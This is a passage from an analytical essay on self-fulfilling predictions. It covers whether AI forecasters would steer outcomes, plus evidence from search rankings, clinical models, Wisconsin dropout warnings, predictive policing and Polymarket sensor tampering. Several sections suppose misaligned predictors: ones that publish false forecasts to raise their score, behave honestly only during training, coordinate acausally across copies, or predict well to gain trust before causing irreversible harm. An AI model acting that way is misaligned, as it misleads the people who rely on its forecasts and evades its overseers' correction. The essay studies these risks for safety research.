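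Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, thought the answer depended on how the predictor is trained. If developers train it on a fixed archive, its forecasts can't affect the outcomes in the archive, and he accepted that it would probably become a dualist. If they instead have it forecast future events and measure its error after those events happen, a predictor that reasons correctly about its own influence will make fewer errors than a dualist, so training will favour it. Maxwell said this sounded like reinforcement learning. Finnveden replied that developers could gradually end up doing reinforcement learning while believing they were still doing supervised learning.

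Finnveden is right that such training favours finding fixed points, even if every update treats the recorded outcome as a constant. Suppose the system forecasts for thousands of banks whose depositors react differently. A dualist will keep making wrong forecasts, so the updates will keep changing it. A network that had learned to work out a correct public forecast for each new bank would need no further correction on average. But these updates would not favour 0.9 over 0.1 where either forecast would prove correct.

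### Influence without self-awareness

Maxwell had offered $100 for a crisp account of how a dualist predictor could go wrong, and a commenter called Bunthut won it. In Bunthut's example, the predictor has a crude belief that the metal box on its user's desk always makes the self-fulfilling prophecy that leads to the most paperclips. The user asks how likely his digital records are to survive for a century. That depends on how hard he works to protect them, which depends on what answer the box gives him. The predictor works out which answers would be self-fulfilling and which of those would lead to the most paperclips. People who distrust digital storage use more paper, so it expects the box to give the lowest self-fulfilling probability. If the box gives that probability, it will be correct, so the predictor gives it as its answer.

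The paperclip goal appears only in the predictor's belief about the box. The predictor doesn't have this goal or recognize itself as the box, but the belief comes true because the predictor acts on it. This also avoids the regress, since a one-line description replaces the simulation. In the bank's case, a system that believed "this newspaper always prints the most alarming forecast that will come true" would print 0.9 every time, and the record would never contradict the belief. However, Bunthut didn't explain how a predictor would come to believe such a rule. Many other rules would confirm themselves equally well, including "this newspaper always prints the calmest forecast that will come true".

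The argument in Maxwell's follow-up post requires the system to hold a much more ordinary belief, that some predictor is reliable. Suppose the system drafts a story about the future in which a newspaper publishes a forecast, and revises the story until its parts fit together. Because the system believes the newspaper's forecasts always come true, it keeps changing the forecast to match the readers' reaction, and stops only at a fixed point, where the forecast matches the reaction it produces.

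Keeping a system ignorant of itself wouldn't stop it from favouring self-fulfilling predictions, because the reliable predictor in its story can be a different machine. In a later comment, Maxwell imagined a system that holds a million draft stories and discards the implausible ones. In each draft, an important person consults another, highly trusted predictor, whose answer differs from draft to draft. The system discards the drafts in which that predictor turns out to be wrong, so only self-fulfilling answers remain. Maxwell also began describing a system that improves a single draft step by step, and realised as he wrote that it might get stuck, because a change that makes one part more plausible can make another less so. He still expected a good search to tend towards fixed points.

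A search for the single most plausible story may also favour predictable outcomes. After the trusted predictor announces a 0.9 probability of a bank run, a story that continues with a run has a 90 per cent chance of being right, whereas after an announcement of 0.6 the best continuation has only a 60 per cent chance. The system will discard the story with the 0.6 announcement unless it has other reasons to expect that announcement. It would then be choosing among fixed points by their predictability, even though it wasn't considering its own score.

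Commenting on Maxwell's first post, Demski thought a critical question was whether a system explicitly makes its prediction a fixed point. If it does, something has to select among the fixed points, even if it is only chance, and that selection gives an optimiser a way to affect the world.

### Whether it would choose the forecast that scores best

The post *predictors as agents* originally argued that a sufficiently powerful predictor would find the fixed points and output the one on which it scored best. In its example, Bob suspects his colleague Alice of plotting against him and looks up what an AI system predicts she will do. If it predicts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her, and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace, and she supports him. According to the post, the system would choose whichever outcome was simpler to predict.

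The post's author later withdrew the argument. Suppose the system gives the quarrel a probability of 70 per cent and the reconciliation 30 per cent, draws one with those probabilities, and whichever it draws comes true. Over many such cases, about 70 per cent will end in quarrels, as the system already predicts. Even if reconciliations are easier to describe accurately, training will improve its descriptions of both without making reconciliations more common. The author now expects the mixture to reflect the learning algorithm's biases, with simpler fixed points getting more weight.

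The mixture shifted in Kosoy's example only because predictions of A sometimes produced B. A better score alone doesn't cause a shift, and predictions of the quarrel never produce the reconciliation, or the reverse.

The withdrawal concerns what training selects, so it doesn't rule out a predictor that searches. *Joint Scoring Rules* mentions that a model might search over possible predictions and compare their expected scores, either by design or because it has learned to. A good predictor of human affairs already has to work out how people choose between options, so it may have much of the ability this requires. It is uncertain whether it would apply that ability to its own output.

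### Accepting error now for later predictability

The essay *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that a capable predictor would model itself and plan. It defines a consequentialist as a system that pursues its objective by considering a wide range of possible actions, without ruling out any route, including manipulative answers and hacking its own hardware. The argument assumes the most reassuring kind of training, in which the predictor learns from a fixed archive and nobody acts on its outputs until training is over.

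Even then, the essay argues, a general system will know that people will act on its forecasts once it is in use. For each forecast, it will already make thousands of decisions about which inputs to attend to and which computations to carry out, and training will have shaped all of them to reduce error. When its options grow to include influencing people, the natural generalisation is to use that influence to reduce error too. The essay treats this as the right default assumption, though not a certainty.

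A commenter replied that gradient descent would remove such behaviour as soon as it appeared. A version of the bank example shows why. Suppose it is too late for the newspaper to affect this month's risk, which is 0.6. But if it announces that a run is certain, the remaining depositors will leave for good, and every later forecast about the bank will be trivially right. The expected quadratic scores are these:

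| Forecast this month | Score this month | Score in each later month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1 |

The false announcement lowers the score by 0.32 now and raises it by 0.48 every month from then on. But an update based on this month's outcome reflects only the drop. At a forecast of 1, the slope of the expected score is −1.6, so training pushes the forecast back towards 0.6.

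The commenter put this in terms of a different quantity. Write $L_\mu(m)$ for the loss that model $m$ would have in the world that results from deploying model $\mu$. Training on observed outcomes then resembles reducing

$$L^*(\mu) = L_\mu(\mu) - \min_m L_\mu(m),$$

which is the model's loss minus the lowest loss that any model could have had in the same world. Taking the loss as the negative of the score, the honest forecast gives zero every month. The false announcement gives 0.32 this month and zero afterwards, because any other model would find the empty bank equally easy to predict. The essay's author objected that a predictor could also reach zero by making the world so random that no model could beat a guess. The commenter answered that training wouldn't hold it there. As long as any pattern remained, an update would favour predicting the pattern over destroying it.

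Whether the gradient objection holds depends on what the training process adds up:

| Training regime | What happens to a predictor that accepts error now for predictability later |
|---|---|
| Fixed archive, then no more updates | Training penalises any attempt made during training, but not one made afterwards |
| Updates on each new outcome, treated as a constant | Training penalises every attempt and never credits the benefit |
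| Reinforcement learning on one question at a time | Training penalises the sacrifice, but rewards influence on the present question |
| Reinforcement learning on the total score for many questions | Training rewards the sacrifice if later gains are large enough |
| Outer selection among several systems | Selection can reward the sacrifice, as Krueger and colleagues found |

The essay's author accepted that an attempt during training would fail, but replied that a capable planner wouldn't make one. It would forecast honestly until its forecasts could affect the world, and by then it might be too late to correct it. The commenter answered first that gradient descent doesn't produce a perfect planner in one step, and an imperfect one would sometimes misjudge whether it was still in training, make a forecast that scored badly and get corrected. Second, a system that behaves well in training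 could do anything afterwards, such as crash or display a picture of a paperclip, so the author needs a reason to single out long-range planning.

The essay's reason is that the system has practised making decisions that reduce error. This has some force, but it gives more support to steering outcomes for a better score now than to sacrificing accuracy now for better scores later. Training shaped each of those small decisions by the error on the current question. If the habit carries over to published forecasts, the system would most naturally announce that a run is certain because that improves its score today. To publish a false forecast for the sake of next year's questions, it would have to aim at something that training never measured.

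### What a historical archive leaves open

In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes set out how many different predictors an archive could produce. It contains no case in which the predictor's own answer changed the outcome, so rules that disagree about such cases can fit it equally well. Take a system that learned only from banks whose depositors saw no forecasts, and suppose that the bank in the running example would have a 0.3 risk of a run if the newspaper published nothing. Several rules give identical forecasts for the archive but not for the newspaper:

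| Rule the system might have learned | Forecast it prints | Risk after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Predict what would happen if nobody read the forecast | 0.3 | 0.246 |
| Report a probability that stays true when published | 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 | The same |
| Maximise the quadratic score on this question | 1 | 0.946 |

A predictor that follows the rule in the top row is counterfactual, because it describes a world without its influence, and the other two are factual. Each could also be myopic or far-sighted, since nothing in the archive links the answer to one question with the difficulty of the next. Rubi and Johannes also distinguish a predictor that aims to be accurate according to its own beliefs when it answers from one that aims to turn out right in the end. The second kind would have a reason to help its forecast come true if it later got the chance, but no such chances arise in the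 archive.

A predictor that describes a counterfactual world may still consider how its answer affects the real one. Rubi and Johannes compare this to someone asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight. The answer is about a fictional world, but the person may still choose it to impress their friends.

Myopia isn't a complete safeguard either. Suppose copies of one system forecast for many towns, and each cares only about its own question. A copy might still misreport, at some loss of accuracy, to make the others' questions easier. It would reason that if it does this, the others are probably doing the same for it, because they run the same program. Rubi and Johannes call a predictor that reasons this way acausal. They hope training will produce one that doesn't, but note that both kinds would behave identically on the archive.

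They do give one reason for optimism, which is that truthful reporting is simpler. A predictor that maximises its score has to estimate the probabilities and then calculate what to report, while a truthful one only has to estimate them. Under a proper scoring rule, the extra calculation doesn't improve the score on the archive, so a learning algorithm that prefers simple models should favour truthful reporting. Simplicity thus supports both Hubinger's argument that a predictor would model itself and this argument that it wouldn't use that model to influence outcomes. Both could hold, because a system could recognise its own forecast and still report only what it believes. Rubi and Johannes are less hopeful about getting a predictor that ignores all the consequences of its answers. They consider it the safest kind, but think it unlikely to arise by default and know of no way to make it more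 likely. They find it at least plausible that training produces myopia, though current methods can't verify that it has.

### Hypotheses with goals of their own

A predictor could also steer outcomes even if it has no goal as a whole. Kosoy made this point in a second comment under Maxwell's first post. She imagined a predictor that keeps many hypotheses about the world, weights each by how well it has predicted, and draws one at random to make each forecast. If the hypotheses are rich enough, some may describe intelligent agents with aims of their own. Such an agent can predict correctly for a long time so that its hypothesis gains weight, then use one forecast to cause something irreversible.

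Suppose a hypothesis like this has a weight of one in a thousand and has always agreed with an honest rival, so the predictor has had no reason to lower that weight. The hypothesis supplies about one forecast in a thousand. One day it supplies a forecast that gives a run on the bank a probability of 0.9, while the honest hypothesis gives 0.1. If the bank survives, the hypothesis's odds against its rival fall by a factor of nine, but the damage may already have happened. If there is a run, those odds rise by a factor of nine. Three such forecasts, each followed by a run, would raise the hypothesis's weight to about 42 per cent.

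It gains so much only because the honest rival ignores the newspaper's influence. A rival that included the depositors' reaction would also have predicted a 0.9 risk once the newspaper had printed 0.9, and the weights wouldn't have changed. So a predictor that understands how readers react is better protected here, although a score maximiser would need the same understanding.

Kosoy also suggested how such hypotheses could arise systematically. A very powerful predictor might consider that its universe could be a simulation run by another agent. Following an argument by Paul Christiano, she warned that agents elsewhere could exploit this by influencing what the predictor expects to see. This scenario is much more speculative than the simpler version, but even the simpler version assumes something close to Bayesian inference over an enormous range of hypotheses, which realistic learning algorithms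 only approximate. Bengio and colleagues' argument that coordinated errors are unlikely to arise by accident partly addresses such worries.

### What language models know about themselves

The relevant experiments on current language models mainly test whether a system can recognise its own output. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes earlier work by Ackerman and colleagues, who found that the chat version of Llama-3-8B could recognise its own text in a variety of tasks, while the base model did poorly. Developers train a base model only to predict text, so this suggests that prediction alone didn't teach the model to recognise its writing. A result from one small model doesn't establish whether the same is true of much more capable ones.

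Other results on self-recognition conflict. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews one study in which several models had some ability to recognise their own outputs, and another in which models picked the answer that looked best, whoever had written it. *Know Thyself?* (2025) reports that models systematically fail to recognise their own outputs.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, examined the internal representations of 25 models with publicly available weights when the same text was presented as the model's own message, the user's, or a system message. In 13 models, the representations distinguished the model's "own" message from the other two. Seven of those 13 could also identify the message as theirs, and no model could do so without this internal distinction. The strongest result without step-by-step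 reasoning came from Qwen3.8-27B, which answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for its own messages and at most 0.07 for the others.

They then edited the mark in six of the seven models. Removing it from a model's own message eliminated nearly all of the model's claims to have written that message, and adding it to a user's message made models claim some texts as theirs. In a guessing game where the right move depended on who had written a message, the edits also changed which role some models took, although nobody had asked about authorship. A model can therefore use information about who wrote a text when deciding what to do.

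But the mark depends on the format of the conversation, not on who wrote the text. If the newspaper's system later read its own forecast in an article, the forecast would arrive as outside material, without the mark, and the system would have to infer that the forecast was its own. Li and colleagues didn't test whether models can make that inference. Recognition rose somewhat with a model's total size but was unrelated to its score on a test of graduate-level science, so developers can't assume that more capable models will have a stronger mark.

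Predicting one's own behaviour is closer to what Maxwell's regress requires. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their answers had a correlation of 0.04 with their real behaviour. Seeing the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. The models' answers about capable AI agents in general matched their own behaviour slightly better, at 0.28, and other models' answers about themselves matched it better still, at 0.35.

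This is poor self-knowledge, but Bunthut's predictor needed only a rough idea of what the box on the desk would do. A model that predicts it will behave like AI systems in general already has one. Training can make that idea more accurate. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models predicted that behaviour better, but the behaviour also changed, so each model was partly describing its earlier behaviour.

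Researchers disagree about whether a model has information about itself that an outsider lacks. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two small models learned to predict their own behaviour and each other's, and neither had an advantage in predicting itself. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which used a different method, found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped predict its behaviour better than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results mixed.

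Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that even the successes don't establish introspection in a strong sense. In one kind of test, simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models that were supposedly reporting on their internal states. In a 2024 study by Binder and colleagues, models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than equally informed outsiders, but Singh and colleagues note that a model could do this by simulating its own computation. Simulation would be enough for steering, though, because the newspaper's system could use it to predict that it is about to print 0.9, without introspecting.

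No model in these experiments made a forecast that would change its own outcome, so the results don't show whether a model would compare possible forecasts or sacrifice accuracy for later questions. A more direct test would describe the bank's depositors to a model and ask for a forecast, telling it in some trials that the newspaper will print its answer and in others that nobody will read it. In the published trials, a forecast of 0.1 or 0.9 would suggest that the model was looking for a correct public forecast, while a forecast that a run was certain would suggest that it was maximising its score. This test would show only what the model does when told about its influence. Testing whether it would take that influence into account unprompted is harder, because researchers would have to leave out the hint and still rule out ordinary forecasting mistakes.

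## What forecasts in use have done to the things they forecast

The depositors' strong reaction to the newspaper is an assumption of the bank example. Real readers may react more weakly or in the opposite direction, and researchers have measured their reactions in only a few places. Some forecasts reinforced what was already happening, while the designers of others hoped their forecasts would help prevent the predicted outcomes. A large effect doesn't show that anyone chose a forecast for that effect, because it may have been unintended.

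### How far a search engine can move its users

A search ranking is in effect a forecast of which results the user will want, and users see the forecast before they choose. In 2022 Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner proposed a measure of the influence this gives a platform, called performative power. Take $N$ users, and let $y_i$ be what user $i$ does now and $y_i(a)$ what the same user would do if the platform switched to an alternative $a$. The platform's power is then

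$$P = \max_a \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\,y_i(a) - y_i\,\bigr| .$$

A platform's power is the average change in outcomes under whichever alternative changes them most. If the newspaper now prints 0.1 and could print any probability, its power over the bank is at least 0.846, because printing 1 would raise the risk of a run from 0.1 to 0.946. The figure depends on which alternatives the investigator includes. It also measures only what a platform could do, and a powerful platform may never use its power.

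Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this power for web search. They couldn't change Google's algorithm, so they wrote a browser extension that rearranged the results on the user's screen. They recruited 85 people, who used it for their everyday searches between September 2023 and January 2024. For each search, the extension randomly left the page alone, swapped two of the top three results, hid advertisements and shopping boxes, or did both. The changes took about 40 milliseconds, and users in an early test gave no sign of noticing them. The final data had 45,625 clicks, almost all of them on Google.

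The top result got 43 per cent of clicks in its usual place and 24 per cent when the extension moved it down one place. Moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 percentage points, so Google's performative power over these clicks is at least 0.27. Advertisements and shopping boxes added to the effect. On searches where a shopping box normally appeared, the top result lost 66 per cent of its clicks when it moved down one place and appeared with advertisements and boxes. The participants were people the researchers knew or could contact personally, so they may not be typical, but the European Commission had found a similar effect for a two-place drop in the United Kingdom.

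Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all the rankings they tested were close to performatively stable. If a search engine ranked results by its own click records, those records would therefore support its current order, even if a different order would suit users better. But the result itself also affected clicks, since Google's usual first result got more clicks in the top position than the usual second or third result did when moved there. The engine could detect this difference by comparing clicks across several orders, but not from clicks on its current order alone.

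The trial was part of an effort to understand a legal case in which people did choose a ranking for its effect. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, 2.42 billion euros over an update to the search algorithm. The update moved rival price-comparison services down the page, often by several places, and displayed Google's own service in eye-catching boxes. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the ruling in 2024. The company steered users to gain traffic for its own service, without a predictor having to discover that the ranking would make them easier to predict.

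### Separating learning from steering

When a predictor's results improve after an update, an identity from Hardt and Mendler-Dünner splits the gain into learning and steering. Let $\phi$ be the model now in use, $\theta$ its replacement, and $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$ the data that people generate while $\phi$ is in use. A model's risk is its expected loss, so the replacement's risk after release is

$$\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) = \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi)) + \big[\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))\big].$$

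Learning reduces the first term on the right, which measures how poorly the new model fits the world as the old model left it. The bracket is the steering term. It is negative if releasing the new model makes the data easier for that model to predict, whether or not its forecasts were chosen for that purpose.

A developer can estimate the first term by running the new model privately while people still see the old model's forecasts. If the loss falls further once the new model's forecasts are public, and nothing else has changed, the further drop is due to steering. Few organisations seem likely to run this test when a simple before-and-after comparison already looks good.

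### Accurate forecasts and worse treatment

Doctors often use predictions to decide whom to treat, so a medical forecast can have much more serious effects than a lost click. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. The hospital trains a model on past records to predict who will survive for six months, and treats only patients with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are those who benefit most from it.

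The case is hypothetical, and the researchers used no patient data. As an illustration, suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour. Radiotherapy doesn't change six-month survival for patients with slow-growing tumours, but raises it from 30 to 50 per cent for those with fast-growing ones. The hospital used to treat everyone, so the model predicts a survival probability of 0.7 for slow-growing tumours and 0.5 for fast-growing ones. The hospital now treats only patients whose predicted probability is above 0.6.

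| | Survivors, slow-growing tumours | Survivors, fast-growing tumours | All survivors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 70 | 50 | 120 | 0.60 |
| After the model | 70 | 30 | 100 | 0.70 |

The AUC, or area under the curve, is a standard measure of how well a model tells patients apart. It is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The hospital's AUC rises because the untreated patients now do even worse than the others. Anyone who monitored only the AUC would think the model had succeeded, although 20 more patients had died.

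At first, a calibration check would give a warning, because the model still predicts 50 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30 per cent survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, if a fixed model was calibrated on past records and remains calibrated after deployment, its use has changed no outcomes. Either treatment stayed the same or the changes in treatment made no difference.

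But hospitals may retrain a badly calibrated model, and many experts recommend updating models when their performance changes. The retrained model predicts a 0.3 chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, the hospital keeps withholding radiotherapy from them, and 30 per cent survive. The model is perfectly calibrated, and its average expected quadratic score is 0.58, better than the original model's 0.54 when the hospital treated everyone. Yet for every 200 patients, 20 die who would have lived with radiotherapy.

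With a different treatment threshold, a model that is only retrained can behave differently from one that maximises its score. If the hospital treats anyone with a predicted chance above 0.4, then 0.5 and 0.3 are both correct forecasts for fast-growing tumours, because 0.5 leads to treatment and 0.3 doesn't. A model that learned from the hospital's old records predicts 0.5, and retraining leaves it there. A model that maximised its score would switch to 0.3. On the existing data, the switch would lower its score for these patients from 0.50 to 0.42. Once the hospital stopped treating them, the score would rise to 0.58. The model's score would end up 0.08 higher than before the switch, and the hospital would lose 20 more patients in every 100.

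No one knows how often anything like this happens in real hospitals. Some doctors hold back treatment when the forecast is bad. In small-cell lung cancer, for example, the Manchester score is meant to keep doctors from overtreating patients who are unlikely to benefit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues don't show that this score harms anyone. In their simulations, some models harmed patients while their AUC stayed stable or rose, even without extreme treatment effects. The AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. Their proofs cover only a simple case, with one yes-or-no patient feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one.

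A good model can also appear to be failing. If doctors give cholesterol-lowering drugs to people the model rates at high risk of a heart attack, and the drugs work, fewer of those people have heart attacks and the model's AUC falls. A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might withdraw it. The researchers recommend measuring patients' outcomes instead, ideally in a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients with other caregivers' patients.

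### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

A dropout warning should likewise prove false if the school acts on it. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a system that estimated each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time and labelled the student low, moderate or high risk. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) call the ideal high-risk label a "self-negating" prophecy, because it should bring the student extra help.

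The system distinguished well between students who would graduate on time and those who would not, with an AUC of 0.80. About 97 per cent of students with a low-risk label graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70 per cent of those with a high-risk label. This gap doesn't measure the labels' effect, because the students were different to begin with. To estimate that effect, the researchers compared 1,888 students whose adjusted scores were within 0.01 of the system's cut-off of 0.785. Students just under the cut-off got a high-risk label, while almost identical students just over it got a moderate one. The researchers estimated that the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by 4.8 percentage points.

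The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a drop of 2 points to a rise of 11.6, so the label may have had no effect. But if the estimate is right, the label helped about as much as moving a student from a school at the 35th percentile for graduation to one at the 85th, which would delight most education officials. The evidence is often too readily taken to mean that the forecasts made no difference.

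Students graduated more often than the system predicted, probably mostly because its scores were poorly calibrated. Effective warnings would also have raised graduation rates above the predictions, but they can't be the main explanation. White students with a score of around 0.35 graduated about 80 per cent of the time, and that gap of 45 points is far larger than the label's estimated effect. The estimate applies only to students near the cut-off, so those with much lower scores might have benefited more, but it is hard to believe that they benefited nine times as much.

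The forecasts could affect dropout only if schools acted on them, and schools had little guidance. The state recommended that they attend to high-risk students first, but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it didn't prescribe how to act on the scores or systematically record what schools did. About two-thirds of districts regularly used the online platform. Perdomo and colleagues also found that facts about a school and its district predicted dropout almost as well as the full set of facts about each student. Five schools accounted for 10 per cent of the state's dropouts. Labelling a student as high-risk could draw a counsellor's attention to them, but it couldn't change school-level conditions such as the budget.

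Former students feared that the label could be self-fulfilling. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes one who said that calling children high risk meant "you're not even giving them a chance". Lower expectations and extra help would have opposite effects, and the comparison at the cut-off measures only the two combined. A small average effect could hide a large benefit to some students and harm to others.

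Wisconsin trained new models every year, so the training data could include outcomes that earlier forecasts had affected. But the state had to wait for students to finish high school before it could use their outcomes. The model for 8th-graders in 2020–21 was trained on students who had been in 8th grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. A forecast therefore took about five years to affect a later model. The system ran long enough for only a few such rounds, so even a strong feedback loop would have been hard to see.

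The training did not select forecasts for their effects. If it had, the resulting predictor would have served the state's aims only part of the time. Helping a student whose chance of graduating rises from 70 to 75 per cent makes the outcome more predictable, so a predictor that maximised its score would gain from that help. But a rise from 30 to 35 per cent makes the outcome less predictable, so the predictor would score better if the school did not help the students most likely to drop out.

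### Patrols and the crimes they record

Wisconsin could check whether each student graduated, regardless of what it had predicted. Police forces have no such independent check on crime, because officers record more of it where they patrol more. A crime forecast that directs patrols can therefore change the data without changing the amount of crime.

Suppose a city divides its patrols between two districts in proportion to the crimes that officers recorded there last month. A patrol in district A finds 10 per cent more crime than one in district B, so the ratio of A's patrols to B's grows by 10 per cent every month. From an even split, A has 72 per cent of the patrols after 10 months, 87 per cent after 20 and 99 per cent after 50, although it has only 52 per cent of the crime. If the two districts have equal crime rates, the ratio doesn't change. A city that has always sent 80 per cent of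 its patrols to A will record 80 per cent of its crime there and keep the same split.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves with a mathematical model that a loop of this kind can keep sending police back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. It also links the problem's severity to the difference in crime rates between areas. Crimes that residents report weaken the loop but don't remove it. Changing the system's inputs removes the loop and lets the system learn the true rates. In the two-district example, the city could divide each district's recorded crimes by the number of patrols it sent there.

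The loop in the example raises the forecaster's score without any attempt to raise it. At the start, the next recorded crime is almost equally likely to be in A or B, so an accurate forecast has an expected quadratic score of 0.50. After 50 months the score is about 0.98. The system's forecasts of its own records are then nearly perfect, but it has no more information about crime than before, and its recommendations are much worse.

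Evidence from working systems is weaker than the mathematics. *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) describes research by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who found that PredPol, a popular policing product, marked predominantly Black neighbourhoods as crime hotspots and so reinforced existing inequities. Arrests there can then become training data for later forecasts. This fits the model, but a full test would compare forecasts with a measure of crime that doesn't depend on where police go, and would follow a city long enough to see whether patrols became more concentrated.

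### Whether recommendations make people predictable

Recommender systems have a similar gap in their data, since users can't click on items the system never shows them. Critics sometimes make the stronger claim that these systems change people's tastes and habits to make them easier to predict. Two different things could make a user's clicks more predictable.

The first is the display. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's example, a platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. The search trial strongly supports this, since 19 percentage points of clicks depended on a single place in the list. But the effect may end as soon as the platform changes the page. A user who clicks on the top result today and a different top result tomorrow may have the same tastes on both days.

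The second is a lasting change in the person, and the evidence for it is much thinner. Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site produced such a change, but they had built shifting interests into their simulated users. The search trial wasn't designed to look for one. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assumed that rearranging one search wouldn't affect how people behaved in the next, and kept the changes small to make that assumption reasonable. They list trust in the platform as one possible reason people click on the top result. If users have learned from years of good results to trust the first link, the search engine has made them more predictable in a lasting way, though mostly by being useful.

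People also seem to resist such influence. Users in the trial still preferred Google's usual first result to its substitutes, so the ranking didn't fully determine their clicks. An experiment on Bing during the European Commission's investigation had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the worse results. A platform that tried to simplify its users' tastes by showing them a narrow range of things might lose those users before it succeeded. This is less reassuring when a change is too slow for anyone to notice, or when people enjoy it.

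A better test would assign people, rather than single searches, to different recommenders for several months. One group would get recommendations from a system trained to predict their clicks, and another would get a varied selection that ignored their past behaviour. Researchers would then show both groups the same new items in random order and see whose choices an outside model could predict more accurately. If the first group were more predictable, the recommender would have changed the people and not just what they saw. The researchers would also need to measure both groups beforehand and track who left, since a site can make its users more predictable on average by driving away the least predictable ones.

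I think the claim is plausible but unproven until someone does this. The short-term effect is large enough to make a lasting one worth looking for, but it isn't evidence that a recommender has learned to seek that effect, because ordinary retraining could produce the same drift.

### People who profit from being right

None of these systems clearly chose a forecast in order to make it come true. People sometimes have the motive and the means to do this, and they can make money from it on prediction markets. On a site such as Polymarket, traders buy shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price of a share is roughly the market's forecast.

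In April 2026 French police began investigating whether someone had tampered with a weather sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris, as Allyn (2026) reported in *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet*. Polymarket used the sensor to settle bets on the city's highest temperature each day. On the evenings of 6 and 15 April, the reading jumped by several degrees, setting the day's official high, and then fell back. According to NDTV Profit's *Polymarket Trader Wins $37,000 After Unusual Paris Temperature Spike*, no nearby station recorded anything similar, and on 15 April one trader bet against a high of 18°C minutes before the reading jumped to nearly 22°C.

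Gazzetta.gr's *Γαλλία* reported that that trader had staked $119, 20 times the account's usual bet, and won $21,398. On both days, traders bet more than twice the normal amount on the airport's temperature, according to The Daily Beast's *Odd Weather Forecast Investigated After Polymarket Spike*. The French weather service, Météo-France, filed a police complaint that mentioned physical evidence on one of the instruments. People on a weather forum suggested that somebody had used a battery-powered hairdryer, but Newsit's *Γαλλία* reported that the cause was unconfirmed. Tampering is still only suspected, although the timing would be quite a coincidence if nobody had interfered.

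If somebody did heat the sensor in Paris, they changed the temperature reading that decided who had won without changing the weather, much as patrols can change crime records without changing crime. Whoever designs the scoring for any predictor has to consider how the outcome gets recorded, as well as whether the predictor can influence the outcome. For example, a score for predicting tomorrow's temperature depends on a thermometer that a person can reach, even though nobody can control the temperature.

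The payment scheme also made tampering unusually attractive. A return of about 180 times the stake implies a market probability of roughly 0.6 per cent. At a probability of 50 per cent, $119 would have returned only about $240. Ordinary proper scoring would have offered almost no reward for tampering, because a forecaster who honestly gave the spike a probability of 0.6 per cent would already expect a quadratic score of about 0.99 out of 1. The case resembles Demski's worry about paying people to beat the current forecast, since a trader earns the most by causing what everyone else thought least likely.

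Polymarket responded by switching to a sensor at another Paris airport, Le Bourget. Bettors still have an incentive to tamper, now with the new sensor. Using the median of several stations would make tampering harder, because a cheat would have to interfere with more than half of them.

Weather betting has kept growing. In August 2026 Polymarket's competitor Kalshi announced that it would settle some weather markets with data from The Weather Company. Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*, reported that trading in Kalshi's climate and weather category was on pace for $1.1 billion a year, and described weather markets as much harder to exploit with inside information. That is probably true, but tampering is a separate problem. The Weather Company will also show Kalshi's probabilities in its app and on its website, which will give market forecasts a much larger audience. That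 audience can't change the weather, so the main weak point is the measurement used to settle the bets.

Most other suspicious bets involve people who may have known something early. Newsit also mentions a CNN investigation into a trader who made nearly a million dollars over two years by correctly predicting American and Israeli military action against Iran. The New York Times raised questions about another trader's winning bets on Senate elections, but Abrams (2026), in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory*, argued that the account's broader trading history suggested other explanations. Even if both traders had inside information, their bets would not have changed the events. The bets would have made the market's forecast more accurate, whereas heating a sensor makes an accurate forecast wrong.

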